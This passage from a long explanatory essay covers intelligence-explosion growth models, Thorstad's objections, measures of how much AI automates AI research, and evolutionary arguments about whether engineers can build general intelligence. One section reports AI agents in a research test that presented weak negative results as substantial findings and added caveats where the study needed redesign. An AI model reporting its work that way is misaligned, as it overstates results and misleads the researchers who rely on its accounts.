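| 20 | about 1 million | 59 months | 240 months | 2,240 months |

In the accelerating case, the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.68 months and so on, and the total approaches 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit within five years. In the slowing case, the twentieth doubling ends after almost 187 years. The three cases are level after the first year, and after two years the accelerating case is only about two and a half months ahead of steady growth. It would therefore be hard to tell them apart from early data.

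No real quantity becomes infinite, so the acceleration must end before month 60. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a large training run takes that long. The doubling time would then stop shrinking after the seventh doubling. This physical limit would prevent the singularity, but A would still grow sixteenfold a year, which is an extremely fast takeoff.

In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, ε is the sum of two effects:

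ε = (effect of existing algorithms on further discovery) + (effect of AI capability on discovery) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability).

The first term is usually below 1, because the easiest discoveries come first. Suppose it is 0.4 and that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent, ε is 0.9 and growth slows. If it speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent, ε is 1.2 and growth accelerates. On this model, even complete automation of research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

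The elasticities can also change as AI improves. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half. Progress could then accelerate for a while and stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect such spurts because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, than with designing new kinds of model.

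Faster revenue growth could strengthen the loop by paying for more chips and data. A company's sales only have to grow fast enough to fund its next round of investment, which doesn't require transforming the whole economy.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than they have evidence for. By an intelligence explosion he means a sustained acceleration that takes AI several orders of magnitude beyond people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such models with a 1960 forecast that fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and there are now a little over 8 billion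 people. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and that growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where AI's growth would level off, and that it could be well past ASI.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad attributes this decline to the problems rather than the researchers, so he thinks replacing people with machines won't prevent it.

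Genewein and colleagues reply that machines would let research effort grow faster. Training eighteen times as many human chip designers took decades. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about fifteen months. Moore's law continued throughout the decline in research productivity because the industry kept adding people and money. The dispute is therefore about whether AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder, which depends on the value of ε. However, extra researchers can't replace experiments, since even a million artificial chemists would have to wait for a reaction to finish.

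Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic's Claude models now generate so much code that human review of it has become the constraint. The objection is sound, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would compress a decade of progress into a year. Removing one bottleneck also makes the next one more valuable to remove, so a constraint need not be permanent.

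Physical constraints ultimately limit hardware growth. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts weaken the case for endless hardware growth, but they apply less to gains from better algorithms, which don't need smaller transistors and are the largest of the three factors in Genewein and colleagues' estimate.

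Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on a leading circuit grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

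METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has since provided a candidate measure. It tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they would take a skilled person, and that length has doubled repeatedly. But whether a gain looks linear or exponential can depend on the unit. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how much more research a more capable AI gets done. Their condition for acceleration is the same whichever scale they use for capability.

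The arguments for an intelligence explosion also have gaps. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who differed fairly little from an average person, designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

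Bostrom gave a more detailed argument, in which AI's rate of improvement equals the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, which he called recalcitrance. He gave reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low, one being that an AI could gain a great deal by reading the Library of Congress. Thorstad doubted that this would suddenly produce superintelligence. Developers have since trained models on text collections of comparable scale. Thorstad was right about superintelligence, but the models did become much more general.

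Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not severely threaten processes that go only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore strongest against the largest versions of the explosion, such as Chalmers's machine that is as far beyond the smartest human as that person is beyond a mouse. It is weaker against an ASI that only slightly outperforms people at everything, because AI might reach that level before the slowdown begins.

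### What AI contributes to AI research

Public tests can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, but reproducing a study is only a first step towards original work. More direct evidence comes from inside the companies, but *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes it as patchy, voluntary and insufficient for forecasting. CSET adds that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

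Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a piece of work, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but reached AL5 in none of the work measured.

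A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is striking, even though Anthropic is assessing its own work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and AI cut that time to zero without changing anything else, the work would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

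Estimates of the speed-up rely heavily on asking staff. Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests other indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If AI were replacing researchers, that share should rise as money moved from salaries to computers.

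Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort. Without more staff or chips, progress would keep its pace only if a 4.5-point gain made AI useful enough to double the research effort again. That is about 15 per cent more effort per point, and a larger increase would speed progress up.

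Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI benefited engineers at all. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those 16 points is 9 per cent a point, and they consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. Crossing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating under its own power, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

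This conclusion is fragile. The survey concerned Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The gain is also unlikely to have been spread evenly across those points, because early coding tools helped less than recent ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms improve. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. Using it instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate. Other evidence raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each improvement takes more effort than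 the calculation assumes.

All these figures treat research effort as a single quantity. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can handle the parts of research that are hardest to score. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access, but it couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

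The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers, then dismissed their hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, had almost all of the same failures.

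Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults were plain enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month, so the result may already understate what the best systems can do. The test can be repeated on each new model with newly written papers.

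The failures fit Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad acceleration. AI could speed up the parts of research that have a clear score, such as cutting the cost of training, while choosing questions and deciding when to abandon a failing approach continued at a human pace. If those judgements take up half of research time, even infinitely fast engineering would only double the speed of research. To speed it up further, AI would have to improve at those judgements too, or make progress with less of them, perhaps by running so many experiments that poor choices matter less.

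## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that engineers can build it?

Engineers have not yet built a system that everyone accepts as an AGI, so they can't use their own work to prove that they can build one. Evolution seems to provide that proof, because it is an unplanned process that has already produced a general intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made this argument in the 1970s, when the best chess programs played like good amateurs and speech programs recognized about a hundred words.

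In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Inventors struggled because their steam engines produced too little power for their weight, but aircraft overtook birds within a few decades of the first successes. Moravec thought AI was similarly short of computing power. He calculated from the rate at which the human visual system processes images that his laboratory's computer was about a million times too slow. He believed engineers could close the gap in ten years.

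He also stated the general principle that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". In his view, evolution and technology both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine partial successes. Technology does this much faster because people can predict simple outcomes and share what they learn.

The comparison is better evidence that AI is possible than that it is close. Birds showed that flight was possible as clearly in 1000 BC as in 1900, but watching them did not give anyone a light engine. A critic, apparently John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", raised a similar doubt in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and suspected that existing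 computers would be enough if someone found the right programs. Both men were partly right, since developers now have far more than a billion times the power of Moravec's machine but also needed neural-network designs that nobody had in 1976.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long. People should get there much faster because they have foresight and evolution does not. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

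Chalmers acknowledged that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck", so he specified in both premises that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and non-miraculously. This makes the step from evolution to engineers safer, but anyone who thinks humans are a fluke will now deny that evolution produced intelligence that way. Chalmers found that claim plausible but offered no test of it.

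### The premise about engineers

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the luck more closely. They set out the argument in four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

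Shulman and Bostrom's argument from problem difficulty uses evolution only to judge how difficult it is to produce intelligence. A result is non-hard if evolution can reach it without extraordinary luck, and engineers could then reach it by any method. In a different version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on computers, so it depends on how much computation that would take.

Evolution can't establish the third premise, about engineers. The usual defence of that premise treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman reasons that if blind search can find something, intelligent search should find it with less effort. People have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution. But evolution has had enormous populations, billions of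 years and a ready-made world in which to test its designs. People can build better jet engines than evolution can, but this doesn't prove that they are also better at building minds.

Two researchers could agree on every fact about evolution and still make opposite forecasts about AI, if one believes that scientists can work out the principles of intelligence in decades and the other believes that scientists don't understand it well enough to search any better than chance. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. People with enough of that optimism don't need the argument, because they expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. The argument matters most to people who expect engineers to match what evolution did easily, but not what it did only through extraordinary luck, because their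 forecast depends on how easily evolution produced intelligence.

### A sample with no failures

Shulman uses the example of sonar to show that the second premise is undermined by an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Humans could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it in bats and dolphins suggests that it isn't absurdly hard to evolve. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was. An engineer therefore can't conclude that sonar and intelligence are about equally hard to build just because both evolved on Earth within four billion years.

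Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life succeeds. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so even one success there would be extremely unlikely. In a large enough universe, intelligence would still evolve somewhere, and the resulting species would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors, just as we do. Its philosophers might wrongly argue that intelligence can't be very hard to produce, since blind evolution produced it.

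The luck could have come at any point in a planet's history. *Observer selection effects*, a text from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists examples such as a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets and the chemical coincidence that produced the first cells. Luck of that kind would make intelligent aliens rare without making AI harder to build, but if the design of brains also took luck, engineers might need the same luck.

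### What can we infer from our own existence?

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this and learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

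The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group to which you count yourself as belonging. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent of people are. Your number is therefore 100 times as likely under heads, and the probability of heads rises to

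1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the further claim that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, and the two effects cancel.

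| Probability of heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you learn it is one of the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then rings one number from the telephone directory if it lands heads or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. SIA treats existing like receiving that call. A critic can answer that people in the directory exist whether or not the phone rings, whereas nobody was waiting to be created. Betting also gives SIA some support. If God repeated the toss many times and everyone guessed tails before seeing a room number, about 1,000 of every 1,010 people would be right. But the guess would be right for only half of the tosses.

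The two assumptions affect the evolutionary argument very differently. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves easily or almost never, so the mere fact that we exist doesn't change the odds. SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies that many times more planets have observers like us. Even if biologists found evidence that otherwise made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion (10^24) times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepts SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^976 to one.

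However, SIA counts only observers who see what we see, so it doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We live on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, fewer observers might be in that position. Shulman and Bostrom also consider civilisations that run computer simulations of people like us. The number of simulated people would depend more on the available computing resources than on how many species evolved intelligence. Allowing for this, SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but it still almost rules out Hard Intelligence.

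SIA strongly supports the evolutionary argument, but it has drawbacks. Anyone who accepts SIA and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that such a universe exists. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". SIA also nearly settles the question before anyone considers the fossil evidence, so the history of life adds very little to the argument.

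SSA's own weakness is that nothing determines the reference class. If you count only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at one-half. But SSA does allow biological evidence to change the answer, provided the selection effect hasn't distorted that evidence.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

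Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, is evidence of this kind. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever human intelligence requires, but not that any other lineage became intelligent.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do. They can remember, signal visually and use tools. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its den several times, and finally comes out, wraps its tentacles round the bowl and pulls the cork.

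Crows and humans have evolved separately for about 300 million years. Shulman and Bostrom cite Betty, a crow that bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Moravec noted that some of the most advanced learning in birds depends on brain regions that mammals lack. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors. According to Moravec, elephants wearing bells have stuffed them with mud before stealing bananas from plantations at night.

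Roth (2015), in *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence*, concludes that complex brains and high intelligence evolved independently several to many times, including in parrots, whales and some insects. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* also lists honeybees, dragonflies and spiders among the animals known for complex cognition.

Several lineages besides our own went from the worm's simple nerves to a crow's level of learning, which is strong evidence that the step was not extremely hard. Suppose a thousand other lineages each had a one-in-a-million chance of making it. The chance of even one success would be about one in a thousand, and the chance of exactly three would be about one in six billion.

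The evidence has limits, though. Animals that behave alike may have brains that work differently, and a crow's methods might not extend to human-level thought, just as Deep Blue's did not extend beyond chess. The octopus, the crow and the elephant also inherited their nerve cells from a common ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once. Such an inheritance can matter. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor might likewise have had some rare feature that later allowed large brains to develop.

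No other living species has reached human-level intelligence either, but this is weak evidence that the last stretch of its evolution was difficult. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, and all other hominids are extinct.

Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm's nervous system, there may be a hard step between clever animals and people, or the worm's brain may have been a rare design that was unusually easy to extend. The third possibility would be less of a problem for AI, because engineers can dissect nervous systems and copy what they find, and models already predict the behaviour of single neurons well. If there is a hard step between crows and people, engineers would have less to copy.

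### Five locks in an hour

The timing of evolution is another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took much of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. On current estimates, intelligence took about four billion years or a little more to evolve, and the brightening Sun will end complex life in roughly another billion. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star.

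Carter considered three explanations. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than a star ages, we should probably have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as it did on Earth, the match with the star's lifetime would be a coincidence. If it typically took far longer, most planets would run out of time, and on the few where intelligence evolved, it would often appear late in the available time. Carter chose the third explanation and inferred that intelligent life is rare.

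He attributed the delay to hard steps, which are evolutionary steps expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson later illustrated such steps with locks. In his example, people must pick five locks in sequence by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Each person has only one hour, and you hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, while each of the other three takes roughly a quarter to a third of an hour. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about that long in a successful attempt. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

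A little algebra shows why. A step with an average waiting time β, much longer than the available time t, has a probability of about t/β of happening by then. For n hard steps in sequence, the probability is proportional to

tⁿ / (β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ).

Among planets that finish within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. The waiting times cancel, so the date at which intelligence appears can't distinguish a hard step from an almost impossible one. It does provide evidence about how many hard steps there were. Earth has used about 80 per cent of its time, which gives these results:

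| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

A handful of hard steps fits the model well, but a hundred would be almost impossible. Carter originally proposed only one or two because he assumed that life on Earth had several billion years left. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), using a shorter estimate of the time left. The model counts against the idea that luck sped up the whole evolution of intelligence through a long series of improbable improvements.

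It also says something about recent history. Suppose there were five hard steps, and human intelligence was the last. The other four would be scattered at random over roughly 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees is about

4 × 6 million / 4.4 billion = 0.5 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in that period.

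A single improbable step in evolution may be enough to undermine the argument, because there is no limit to how improbable one step can be. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical intelligence made of two connected modules, an easy one that selection gradually improves and a hard one that appears by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that human language might have required an improbable combination of mutations that were individually useless. Other researchers think that language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did.

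The timing model can also miss dead ends. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can't develop into a human-like brain, and it fills the niches where a better one might have arisen. Intelligence would be rare, yet the timing of evolution on the planets where it arose would look normal. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* adds that competition from a faster route to a dead end could make critical steps appear sooner where they do occur, although it calls the idea speculative. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might also enter dead ends, but could abandon a failing design more easily than evolution can.

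Shulman and Bostrom find that under SSA the evidence is mixed and perhaps gives the evolutionary argument moderate support. The animal evidence and the small number of recent hard steps both favour the argument, but the late arrival of intelligence counts against the view that the whole evolutionary process was very easy.

### Rare chance or late oxygen?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put Carter's argument into a statistical model. They considered four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They first assumed that the waiting time for each transition was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the time a fast bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years. Then they updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that nobody would observe a failure.

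Before the update, there was an 18 per cent probability that the waiting times gave intelligence more than a 1 per cent chance of evolving during Earth's lifetime. Afterwards, that probability was 0.03 per cent. The dates rule out very fast transitions, which would have happened sooner, but not very slow ones. A second independent origin could rule those out. For instance, finding life unrelated to all known organisms would show that the origin of life is not astronomically unlikely.

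The result depends heavily on the longest waiting times the model allows. If no transition could have an expected wait of more than about 4 billion years, the model would give a 50 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonable, but someone who thinks that selection finds gradual routes to complex traits would not. The fossil dates can't be used to settle this disagreement, because they fit a wait of a trillion years as well as a much longer one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also acknowledge that adopting SIA would reverse their conclusion.

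Their result weakens forecasts of AI less than it first appears to, because engineers don't have to create life, cells with nuclei or sexual reproduction to build AI. If the origin of life is a one-in-a-trillion event but brains like ours usually evolve once there are animals, then intelligent life is very rare, but the argument from problem difficulty still holds.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Carter could think of no particular reason for evolution to be delayed, but they propose that early Earth was unsuitable for complex animals and that conditions took geological time to change. Each major step could have followed fairly soon after the environment allowed it. Humans would then have appeared late because Earth became habitable for them late.

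They also explain why a step might look unique without being improbable. The first lineage to make it may take the available resources and shut out later ones. It may destroy the conditions it needed, as oxygen-releasing organisms changed the atmosphere in which life began. Or other lineages may have made the same step and died out without leaving recognisable traces. Algae and plants, for example, descend from a cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic species in that group. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

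Mills and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. Tool use, problem-solving and learned traditions all occur in other species, and humans may have removed their nearest competitors, possibly including Neanderthals. They claim only to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it or shown that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried adding an oxygen delay to their own model. This made faster transitions more plausible, but the model still assigned over 60 per cent of the probability to cases where intelligence has less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. The delay can explain why humans arrived late, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps were easy.

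The explanation offered by Mills and colleagues does limit how many hard steps there could have been in the final stretch. If that stretch could begin only about 800 million years ago, when there was enough oxygen, and about 1.1 billion years remain, then humans appeared 42 per cent of the way through the window. If the window contained four hard steps, only about 3 per cent of the planets where intelligence evolved in time would have it this early, compared with 42 per cent if it contained one. The explanation therefore weakens Carter's case that intelligence is rare and makes a long series of lucky accidents in the evolution of brains less likely, but it leaves room for a single very improbable one.

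### What does evolution add now that AI exists?

When Moravec wrote, natural intelligence was by far the best evidence that artificial intelligence was possible. Today's systems are better evidence because they show directly what engineers can do, which evolution could never show, and because they are free of the selection effect. Humans would exist whether or not neural networks worked, so the networks' success is informative in the same way as the evolution of sonar. A system such as GPT-6 Astra, with its near-perfect results in research-level mathematics, should therefore influence a forecaster more than any calculation about coin tosses and distant planets.

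However, language models learn from human text, so AI is not a second, independent origin of intelligence. This matters for forecasting only if developers need abilities that such text can't teach.

The animal evidence remains useful for long-term memory and object permanence, where current AI systems are still weak. Crows hide food and deceive potential thieves, and elephants remember for decades. Several animals evolved good memories and flexible behaviour separately, so those abilities are unlikely to require extraordinary luck.

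Language and abstract reasoning are the best candidates for a recent hard step in evolution, because no other animal has them at a human level. AI systems already do both well, which suggests that engineers can reproduce some of what made humans unusual. Evidence from animals suggests that the abilities AI still lacks are not extremely hard to evolve. None of this establishes that engineers can combine all these abilities in one system, or when they will.

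Evolution has produced no example of superintelligence, so forecasters need separate evidence that it is possible. Moravec expected machines to surpass biology as aircraft had surpassed birds, and thought evolution had lacked the time and space to make smaller and more efficient minds. But engineers needed evidence beyond the existence of birds to show that supersonic flight was possible.

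## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Engineers who never worked out the principles of intelligence might still produce it by rerunning evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that carry out evolutionary search. Like the argument from problem difficulty, it assumes that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck. But it relies on computing power rather than engineers' skill, because it assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, within a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through.

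Estimates of the computing required use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so the total work is measured in FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A slow computer can do any amount of work if it runs for long enough.

### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Much of earlier evolution went into developing the chemistry that powers cells, which engineers can skip because computers run on electricity. Testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. Testing a brain means running it, so they count neurons rather than animals.

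About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

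The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail is needed. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and a model that divides each neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more again. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units can be 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than the simple one. The cost per neuron therefore ranges from about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than life:

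10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10 FLOP/s) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would mean that simulating a neuron takes a thousandth of an operation per second, far less than any model they mention requires. Other writers have repeated the range, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in a 2018 paper quoted in Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* (2020).

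The correction strengthens their conclusion that the computing was out of reach. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the K computer's speed by about 10^15, to 10^31 FLOP/s. That is only the bottom of the printed range, and a thousandth of the corrected minimum.

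### What a designer could skip

Natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because it favours a cleverer brain only where that brain leads, on balance, to more offspring. In a very dangerous environment, few animals live long enough to benefit from what they learn. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring.

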